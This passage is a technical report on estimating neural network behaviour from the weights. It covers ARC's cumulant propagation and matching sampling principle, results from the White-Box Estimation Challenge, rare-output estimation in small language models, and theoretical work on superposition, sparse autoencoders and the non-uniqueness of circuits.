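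The mean squared error is averaged over random weights, so the theorems give no guarantee for any particular network. Sampling doesn't have this limitation, because its error depends only on how much the network's output varies. The theorems also don't establish how wide a network has to be before the method outperforms sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, so a deeper network would need to be wider. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an account of the same work, lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem. The theorems don't cover ReLU, because it isn't a polynomial, but the team expects that they could extend the proofs to it, and they used it in most of their experiments.

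### Products of random conditions

ARC has used a similar approach on problems that look quite different. Its *Competing with sampling* discusses how to estimate the share of all directions that lie in every one of k random half-spaces, where a half-space consists of the points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. This share is also how often k random ReLU neurons are all active. For two half-spaces, the presumption of independence gives 1/4. If the unit vectors that define them have a dot product of 0.1, the exact answer is about 0.266, so the estimator has to account for how the vectors overlap.

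The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats this as one case of the general problem of estimating the average of a product F(c₁, x)F(c₂, x)…F(cₖ, x) over x, where the c's are random. For half-spaces, each factor is 1 if x lies in the corresponding half-space and 0 otherwise. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step, it simplifies the running product by keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average, given what the remaining factors could be. For half-spaces, it keeps a low-degree polynomial.

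The same approach can estimate how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula with three terms per clause. For half-spaces and formulas, ARC roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC is further behind on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. The approach relies on the high symmetry of all these problems.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is the full form of ARC's conjecture that estimates from weights can compete with sampling, given the right advice. It concerns a network M with weights θ and two inputs, c and x, which are both strings of random bits. The aim is to estimate the network's average output over x for a given c. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an advice string π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that three conditions hold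 for every ε > 0:

1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs.

The random context c prevents the advice π from just containing the answer. ARC's first version had no c, so π could contain the network's average output and G could return it. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in a short string. Useful advice must then contain information about how the network works that helps with most values of c. ARC doesn't require G to be accurate for every c, because c might be the code of an arbitrary program, and π can't depend on c.

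The word "mechanistic" in the third condition has no formal definition. ARC uses it to mean that G should deduce its estimate from the structure of the network. As a rule of thumb, this excludes random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC says the rule isn't entirely correct. Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, on average over its random draws, without any advice. The principle therefore goes beyond sampling only in its third condition, so nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands. ARC still considers its sense of the word clear enough to guide research.

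The argument for the principle is similar to the one behind the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs behave like separate coin tosses, a gap that large can't be chance, so some structure must explain it. Perhaps several gates are correlated because they share an input, and the advice can include this fact. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The advice then need only list those bits, and G can try all 1,024 combinations.

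The second case also shows why ARC asks only that G match sampling. If G has time for only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it has to use the estimate that half of the others give 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of the error from sampling, which is better but not dramatically.

With more structure, the advantage can be enormous. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three one-in-a-million conditions hold at once. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million, or a few times more for a reliable figure.

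The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC answers that a full explanation would include the common cause.

The principle also has versions for computer programs. In one, θ is a program that stops after at most a million steps. An estimator that worked for all such programs, with suitable advice, would also work for every network design. In another, c is a random program and there is no advice, so G would have to search for structure by itself. ARC also has a version without ε, in which G only has to match a single run. Treating m runs and their average as one larger network recovers something close to the original.

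### An explanation that grows during training

Good advice is little use if nobody can find it, so ARC's "train and explain" version specifies where the advice comes from. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, where s contains the random starting weights and the random choices of data. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The error condition then averages over s as well as c.

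In effect, E runs alongside training and records each piece of structure as it forms. If this took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can find the worst weights and E the most helpful advice.

G doesn't have to check the advice, a major difference from the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is high by pure luck. E can detect that this happened but may have no short proof of it, so G has to use the advice without proof. ARC thinks this is acceptable because E is guaranteed to be accurate on average over training runs. Letting G check the advice would require giving it more time, by a factor equal to the length of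 θ, which would probably be too slow in practice.

ARC hopes eventually to use such estimates for training. Ordinary training can't respond to a dangerous event that never appears in its samples. A mechanistic estimate might show how the event could happen, and gradient descent could then make it less likely.

### Why the method fails on trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the cumulants it drops are small. Training can make some of them large. Suppose a network has learned the parity of four random bits, y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, where each bit is 1 or −1. Any four of the five values x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and y are independent, so every cumulant of two, three or four different values is zero. The cumulant of all five is 1. A method that stops at fourth order would treat all five as independent. Suppose a later neuron is active exactly when the product of the five values is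 −1. The product is always 1, so the neuron is never active, but the method would estimate that it is active half the time.

Tracking every fifth-order cumulant is impractical, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10¹⁵ of them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that advice could identify the few that matter. It compares the task to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and the inductive step would be a method for updating the advice after each step of gradient descent. It expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

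ARC began with a two-layer MLP with a very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer. Even here, ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work, because for some second-layer weights, the high-order cumulants are the largest. ARC's method instead approximates the last neuron's input by a high-degree polynomial, whose coefficients it receives as advice. Each cumulant of that input is then an infinite sum of terms built from the coefficients. In 2025 ARC believed that E could learn the coefficients during training. But ARC could approximate the sums by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and it was still looking for a faster way.

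Another idea is to treat trained weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. The advice would describe that distribution, and this description would also compress the weights. A method for random networks could then estimate the network's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this works as stated, because a network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights and use only the result. The structure that matters would then be in that result, and compressing the weights might not reveal it.

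## Tests of weight-based estimates against sampling

For random networks, theorems guarantee that cumulant propagation outperforms sampling once the layers are wide enough, but they don't give the required width. To find it, Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 neurons per layer. They ran each network about 17 billion times to get reference values, then divided each method's squared error by the variance of the output. In these units, sampling with N runs has an error of 1/N, so an estimate with an error of one in a million is as accurate as sampling with a million runs.

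### Random networks of width 256

With 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. For the same amount of computation, they typically did 10 to 100 times better, and sometimes more than 100 times better. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm began to lose to sampling when it tracked cumulants up to fourth order.

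Quasi-Monte Carlo, a more sophisticated form of sampling, replaces random inputs with a list that covers the input space more evenly. The same list works for any network. In these tests, quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did.

On wide networks, the error of the order-K method fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, as the theory predicts. On narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Without the refinements for repeated neurons, the error stopped falling as width increased. Networks with two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

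All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured in seconds on Nvidia B200 processors, the algorithm still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but it generally compared worse than the operation counts suggest. Most of the time went on a small share of the operations, which the team had written in slow Python code. The counts also leave out redundant work that the code does. For example, the third cumulant of three neurons is the same for all six orderings of the neurons, so it is counted only once, but the code calculates it repeatedly. Wu and colleagues expect that better code would close most of the gap, but they haven't shown this.

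### Events too rare to sample

The more interesting test for safety is how well the method estimates small probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a 4-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They gave the third-order method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

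If the true probability is one in 570,000, which is 100 times below 1/5,695, sampling returns zero about 99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer at least 100 times too high. Its typical error is ten times the true probability, so always guessing zero would be better. In this range, the typical error of cumulant propagation was under 30% of the true probability. It remained more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. For much rarer events, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

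One alternative used the sampled runs to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then computed the probability from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. This did worse, mainly because it ignores third and higher cumulants. Even slight skew matters a great deal in the tail. For a variable with variance 1 and third cumulant 0.1, the first correction to the Gaussian raises the chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean by about 12%, and triples the chance of landing more than five above it.

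Another alternative used samples to estimate the third cumulant as well. It was more accurate than the Gaussian curve but less accurate than cumulant propagation, which calculates the cumulants from the weights. The second comparison is particularly direct because both methods treat the threshold in the same way and differ only in where they get the cumulants.

### Training without samples

An estimate calculated from weights changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can train a network on it. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Both networks had 4 hidden layers, with 16 neurons per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student. The teacher's weights were random.

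The loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's output A and the student's output B, which equals

(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation can estimate all these terms by treating the two networks as a single network that receives the same input twice. The student learned this way, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which used batches of 36 samples so that each step took about the same amount of computation.

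One possible reason is that the student stops being random as it trains. Wu and colleagues also suggest that sampling errors tend to cancel out over many training steps, because sampling estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A mechanistic estimate has no random error, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step, and those errors add up.

This experiment was much too small to test the main hope for such training, which is that a network could learn to avoid a disaster that never appears in its samples. Ordinary training easily found useful examples here.

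### A contest on deeper networks

Wu and colleagues designed both the algorithms and the tests. In May 2026, ARC opened the problem to outsiders through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs. Only the estimates for the final layer count towards the score.

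AIcrowd multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the computing budget the program used, so methods that use less compute score better. This multiplier had a minimum of 0.5 in the original rules, while Phase 2 participants report a minimum of 0.1. If a program exceeds the budget, AIcrowd sets its prediction for every neuron to zero. The final ranking uses new networks generated from a secret random seed, which penalises programs tuned to the public ones.

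The rules allow any method, including sampling. But in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. It also admitted that its own methods break down as networks get deeper.

The theorems don't cover networks that are deep for their width, where the conjectured error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. The experiments of Wu and colleagues at width 256 roughly agree with this, while the error of sampling, in the same units, doesn't grow with depth. The contest used three network shapes, which differ considerably on this measure:

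| Round | Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | (L/n)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 1/32,768 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 1/512 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 1/262,144 |

In both main phases, the budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network, so plain sampling has an error of about 1/65,000. If the unknown constant in the conjecture were 1, a third-order method would have a much larger error than sampling in Phase 1 and a quarter of sampling's error in Phase 2. The real constant could be quite different, but as predicted, sampling was more accurate in Phase 1 and the weight-based method was more accurate in Phase 2.

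### Phase 1: better ways to sample

Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge opened in June 2026 with $50,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) described that phase's networks as a substantially harder target. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling.

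The details come from participants' own reports, mostly about scores on public test networks. skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for a plain sampling reference. This is 4.2 times better, partly because the score is discounted for using only 64% of the budget. The error itself was 2.7 times lower than the reference figure.

Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, report a score of 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ for an entry that chose its test inputs by a fixed rule instead of at random. The entry also used a control variate, a related quantity whose true average is known. If the sample average of that quantity is too high, the estimate we care about is probably off as well, and we can adjust it. The entry combined these methods with a calculation from the weights of the early layers, so it was partly analytical, but it still depended on running the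 network.

The same team also entered a method based on cumulant propagation. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for it, which is 18 times worse than the team's other entry and about 2.5 times worse than skye_nygaard's figure for plain sampling.

Some participants avoided sampling on principle. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, argues that quasi-Monte Carlo still just runs the network many times. Pepper's program passes means, second moments and some third-cumulant information through all 32 layers, using an update rule learned from data. It doesn't sample the network it is given, but its estimates aren't purely deduced either, because the rule's accuracy comes from fitting examples.

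These reports may not be typical of the strongest entries. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, warns that the score prizes give entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. It cites one entrant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of which had no public explanation.

Phase 1 showed that improving sampling was easier than replacing it for networks this deep and narrow. This doesn't refute ARC's prediction, because the prediction is about the best possible algorithm and entrants had only weeks to find one.

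### Phase 2: wider networks

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A win for those methods would therefore support the theory about wide networks, but it wouldn't show that the problem with depth had been solved.

*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, is the most detailed public account. It reports a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for an entry based on cumulant propagation, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for sampling. The entry's score is over 200 times better because its error was about 56 times lower and it used only a quarter of the budget. It ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September 2026.

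The main obstacle was the amount of computation, since ARC's most efficient third-order algorithm would need 3.7 times the budget at this size. Each ReLU layer makes the distribution of values slightly more lopsided, and the weights of later layers carry that lopsidedness forward. 504aldo stores each layer's contribution separately and compresses the older ones. The older ones couldn't be dropped, because keeping only the four or five most recent made the error at least six times larger.

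Calculating the fourth cumulants would also have taken too much computation. But 504aldo found that one part of them was nearly proportional to the covariances, so a single number per layer could replace a large calculation. This halved the error. The numbers came from fitting eight public networks, and 504aldo says the reason for the pattern is an open question, so the method relies partly on an unexplained regularity as well as on deduction.

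Covariance propagation on its own was less accurate. 504aldo reports that ARC's example program used only about 2% of the budget, but had roughly three times the error that sampling would have with the full budget. It still scored better than sampling because the scoring rewarded using less of the budget.

The leading entries had slightly lower errors than 504aldo's and used only about 15% of the budget. 504aldo doesn't know how they work, but suspects they represent the cumulants in a quite different way. The public evidence shows that at least one strong entry derives its estimates mostly from the weights, but not whether the leading entries do.

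Language models did much of this work. 504aldo reports choosing the directions and running the experiments while Claude wrote all the code. Pepper lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. ARC encouraged this, partly to see whether language models can make progress on its problems when there is a clear score to improve. It was less sure that people would learn anything general from the resulting programs, so it also offers prizes for explained methods. ARC writes in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code.

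As of 7 October 2026, neither phase appears to have official winners, so all these rankings are provisional. AIcrowd was still testing Phase 1 entries on unseen networks when it announced Phase 2, which accepts entries until 17 October. One participant says the winners will be announced on 15 November.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

The contest used only networks with random weights. According to ARC's announcement, estimating the behaviour of trained networks from their weights is hard even for tiny models.

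Cumulant propagation is also difficult to apply to language models because it needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs that are available only as examples as an open problem. Small image classifiers are more manageable. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fischer and others, who used the means and covariances of each class of images to train small networks on handwritten digits.

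In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a trained language model's top prediction would be a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and simple artificial distributions over inputs. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use computation equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model.

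One approach was importance sampling, which changes how often each input appears so that the rare output becomes more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to guide the search for suitable inputs.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a simple probability distribution to its internal values or output scores. It then uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often the rare output occurs. One version treats the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as Gaussian, much like the Gaussian alternative in the threshold experiment.

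Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Both rely on running the model, so neither deduces its estimate from the weights alone. Importance sampling also has to find inputs that produce the rare output. It would fail on the network from the start of this report that uses a one-way function to check a password, because the search would be unlikely ever to find the password. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input, but its accuracy depends on rare cases following the same pattern as common ones, which the password would not.

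### Very small trained networks

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, to make learned structure more manageable to study. AIcrowd's *problem setup* recommends it to contestants for examples of how understanding a network's structure can save computation. The models have 8 to 1,408 weights, so even the largest is thousands of times smaller than the random networks in Phase 2.

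Some of the networks read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights that does this for lists of three numbers. It has also put substantial effort into one with 432 weights that handles lists of ten, but hasn't fully explained it.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to estimate. Cumulant propagation can handle a random network with nearly 17 million weights, but training may have made the cumulants it drops important even in a network with only 432 weights. Results on large random networks show that calculating from weights can beat sampling, including for events that sampling would miss, but there appears to be no published case of this for a trained language model.

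## What theory says about features and subnetwork circuits

Unlike computing an estimate from weights, most interpretability research on language models requires someone to say what the network represents. Its findings are usually about features (directions in a layer's activations) or subnetwork circuits. Researchers have now proved some theorems about how many features a layer can use and when a tool can recover them. They have also run experiments on very small networks to test whether only one subnetwork circuit produces a given behaviour.

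### How many directions fit in a layer

In a layer with d neurons, at most d directions can be perpendicular to each other. Language models seem to represent far more than d features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features are represented as directions that are only nearly perpendicular and so overlap slightly.

We can count how many such directions fit by choosing them at random. Give each direction d entries, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, so that its length is 1. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, and the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Since N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²e^(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 when

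N = e^(dε²/4),

so at least one choice of N directions has no such pair.

With a maximum overlap of 0.1, the formula gives about 22,000 directions for d = 4,000, 485 million for d = 8,000 and 72 billion for d = 10,000. These are lower bounds, and the true maximum can be much larger. For d = 1,000 the formula gives only 12, although 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions exist.

Suppose a layer's activation vector is the sum of the active features' unit directions. To test for one feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The feature contributes 1 if it is active, and every other active feature adds the overlap between its direction and the one being tested. With four active features and overlaps of at most 0.1 in absolute value, an absent feature scores at most 0.4 and a present one at least 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.5 always distinguishes them.

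The readings are usually reliable with many more active features, because random overlaps partly cancel. For d = 4,000 and 50 active features, the typical error is about √(50/4,000), or 0.11. With 2,000 active features, it is about 0.7, which exceeds the cut-off and makes the readings unreliable. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

### Computing with stored features

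A layer also has to compute with its features, which takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* by counting the different tasks a network might have to perform.

For example, suppose a layer has to replace each of a billion features with another, according to some one-to-one list. There are (10⁹)! possible lists, and the weights must record which one applies. That takes about 28 billion bits. With 8 bits per weight, it means about 3.6 billion weights, or a square matrix with about 60,000 neurons on each side. By the formula above, about 8,300 neurons are enough to store a billion features with overlaps of at most 0.1. (The gap appears only when there are very many features. For a million, the same calculation gives about 1,500 neurons for the task and 5,500 for storage.)

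Adler and Shavit mainly study the task of computing m′ logical ANDs, each of two chosen input features. They show that this takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons if each weight has a fixed number of bits. The bound doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected. It also holds, up to a constant, for networks that are wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n such features, even though it could store exponentially many.

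They also construct a network that comes close to this limit. In the simplest case, each input feature belongs to only one AND, and each AND gets its own random set of neurons. Every neuron in the set receives both inputs and computes their AND with the ReLU gate introduced earlier. Different sets share some neurons, which creates noise. Averaging over each set makes the noise small, and a further threshold removes it. Features that belong to many ANDs need other methods. The full construction uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers, and it makes no errors. But it assumes that only a few inputs are active at once, and the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

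*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and is active when at least two of them are. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both active, we average the outputs of the neurons that receive both. Some of these neurons will be active because of a different pair, such as features 1 and 5, but they are a small share of the total.

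| Task | Neurons needed, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Store m features | log m is enough |
| AND of all pairs of m features, one layer | √m is enough, ignoring powers of log m |
| Many layers of logic gates, m gates per layer | m^(2/3) is enough, ignoring powers of log m |
| m′ chosen ANDs, with inputs and outputs in superposition | between √(m′ log m′) and √m′ · log m′ |

The second row is consistent with the lower bound, even though m features have about m²/2 pairs. The layer computes every pair, so its weights don't have to record which pairs matter. Whoever reads the results chooses the pairs, and the neuron count doesn't include that choice.

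In the third row, small errors could grow exponentially from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that push each feature's value back towards 0 or 1. If language models do something similar, small changes to their activations should have little effect on their outputs. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this in GPT-2 Small, but call it weak evidence.

### What a probe can show

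Researchers often look for a feature by training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the feature from a layer's activations. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a probe can find the AND of any two input features. A successful probe may therefore have found a combination that the network never uses, and some features found by sparse autoencoders may also be such combinations. This could explain an earlier report that probes can detect arbitrary exclusive-or combinations of concepts in language models.

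A probe may also detect a feature that the next layer cannot use. Suppose the inputs fill a square, one feature is "the point is right of centre" and the other is "the point is above centre". For each feature, a straight line separates the points that have it from those that don't, but some points lie arbitrarily close to the line. Hänni and colleagues prove that no MLP layer can make the AND of these two features linearly separable. They therefore suggest a stricter definition, which requires a linear readout to be within ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every input.

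All these results concern features that are either on or off, and most describe what happens as the number of features grows without limit. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether most features in real networks are sparse.

### Reading the code from the weights

The networks in these proofs have hand-designed weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looks for similar designs in small networks trained by gradient descent. It sorts the weights and biases by sign and studies the resulting patterns.

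In Adler and Shavit's construction, two inputs to the same AND have positive weights to the same set of neurons. If a trained network uses this method, matching sets of positive weights should show which inputs it combines, even though any single neuron belongs to several sets. According to Adler and Shavit, the later work found this method in small trained networks. Adler and colleagues describe complete explanations of several such networks.

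Unlike methods that study activations, this one doesn't depend on choosing the right inputs, but so far it covers only networks that compute Boolean functions. In a language model nobody knows the input features in advance, and nobody has shown that the signs of the weights would be enough to find them.

### When a sparse autoencoder finds the true features

A sparse autoencoder has to find the features from activations alone. Its learned list of directions is called a dictionary. Even if a few of these directions add up exactly to an activation vector, they may not be the right ones. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Then

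(3, 1) = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1).

Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but they have no feature in common.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions that exclude this kind of ambiguity. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of true features with coefficients that are never negative, and that:

- at most a fixed number of features are active at once;
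- a feature is not too faint, on average, when it is active;
- any two features are nearly perpendicular;
- any two of the n features rarely occur together, so that the share of one feature's appearances that include the other is far below 1/√n.

They prove that, under these conditions, the data determine the directions of the features almost exactly. Any other set of features that fits the data and meets the conditions must either be nearly the same or split some of the original features into several parts.

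The last condition is probably the hardest for language to meet. With 10,000 features, it requires any two to appear together in far fewer than 1% of the cases where either appears. A feature for legal documents and one for the word "plaintiff" would surely violate it. The condition also mattered in tests on artificial data with 256 features, where the share of features that an autoencoder recovered fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√n, or 1/16.

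Chen and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm can find all the true features. The algorithm controls how often each neuron of the autoencoder is active by adjusting a constant added to the neuron's input. The proof covers a simplified version in which this constant is fixed, and it assumes that the true features are random Gaussian vectors. Chen and colleagues tested a more practical version on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Separate runs found the same features more often than separate runs of TopK, a standard method that keeps only the k strongest features for each input. But an older method was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. Nobody knows the model's true features, so the tests couldn't show whether any method had found them.

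*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery under a different condition, extreme sparsity. In the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature, a large enough autoencoder achieves the lowest possible loss only by recovering the true features. When more features are active at once, the autoencoder's description can shrink or omit some of them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the lowest-loss solution.

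*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies whether two training runs find the same features, a weaker property that anyone can test. If they don't, at least one has failed to find the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that either run found them, since both could be wrong in the same way.

They prove that two runs will nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the features, if both reconstruct the activations accurately and a few other conditions hold. The most important condition is that the features used for any two inputs are close to perpendicular as a group. Features must also occur in enough different combinations, so no two can always appear together. The disagreement approaches zero as the reconstruction error does. They also prove that two runs can agree on the dictionary and still describe the same activations differently,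 because some dictionaries allow several equally accurate descriptions.

On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues' most elaborate autoencoder gave almost identical results in every run. They then trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 4,096 directions and 40 active features per input. Two runs of TopK shared roughly 23 of the 40 active features. Allowing negative feature values raised this to about 31. The elaborate version had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs shared only about 22 features. Nelson and colleagues attribute this low overlap to difficulties in training.

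None of this shows that language models meet the conditions of the theorems. Nelson and colleagues say that learned dictionaries approximately satisfy the condition about groups of features, but they measured an average, while the theorem needs a limit that holds for every observed combination. Their reconstruction errors on Pythia, 0.15 to 0.18 for activations scaled to length 1, are also far from zero. The theorems give reasons why sparse autoencoders might work and suggest ways to improve them, but they don't certify any features reported in a language model.

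### Many explanations for one behaviour

Similar doubts apply to subnetwork circuits. As explained earlier, finding the smallest one is hard in general, and a certificate that a search keeps returning the same circuit doesn't rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for other circuits in networks small enough to try every possibility.

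Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 subnetwork circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed all the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per subnetwork circuit.

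One reason for such a large number is that a single neuron can be interpreted as several different gates. For bits x and y, ReLU(x + y) outputs 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any value above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Another reason is that XOR has several formulas, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

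Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. In each test, they changed a step in the algorithm and the matching neurons in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing every test didn't establish which algorithm the network used.

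The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid subnetwork circuits in its last few layers alone.

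These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two subnetwork circuits may differ only by a neuron that has no effect. Choosing the simplest explanation would eliminate many of the circuits, but Méloux and colleagues report that this still left more than one. They also acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The questions had two steps. For example, the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* was "Scar", but reaching it required first identifying Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one, such as "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer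 above the correct one.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to reverse the preference in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. This result is based on the models' scores for the two answers, and Yavuz didn't check what the models would write in those cases. So changing an answer by editing a group of neurons doesn't show that no other group matters. But finding two such subsets isn't the same as finding two complete explanations, since two neurons in one chain of steps could each break it.

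Another of Yavuz's experiments suggests that the group may not contain the relevant information. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the first 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. These neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

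### Whether uniqueness matters

One reply is that several explanations may each be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and give an example from interpretability. When critics objected that a method could activate pathways a model doesn't normally use, the method's defenders answered that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

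This is a good answer for some purposes. A proof of accuracy needs only one explanation that leads to a tight bound. ARC's estimators likewise need only one piece of advice that works, even if many others would work too.

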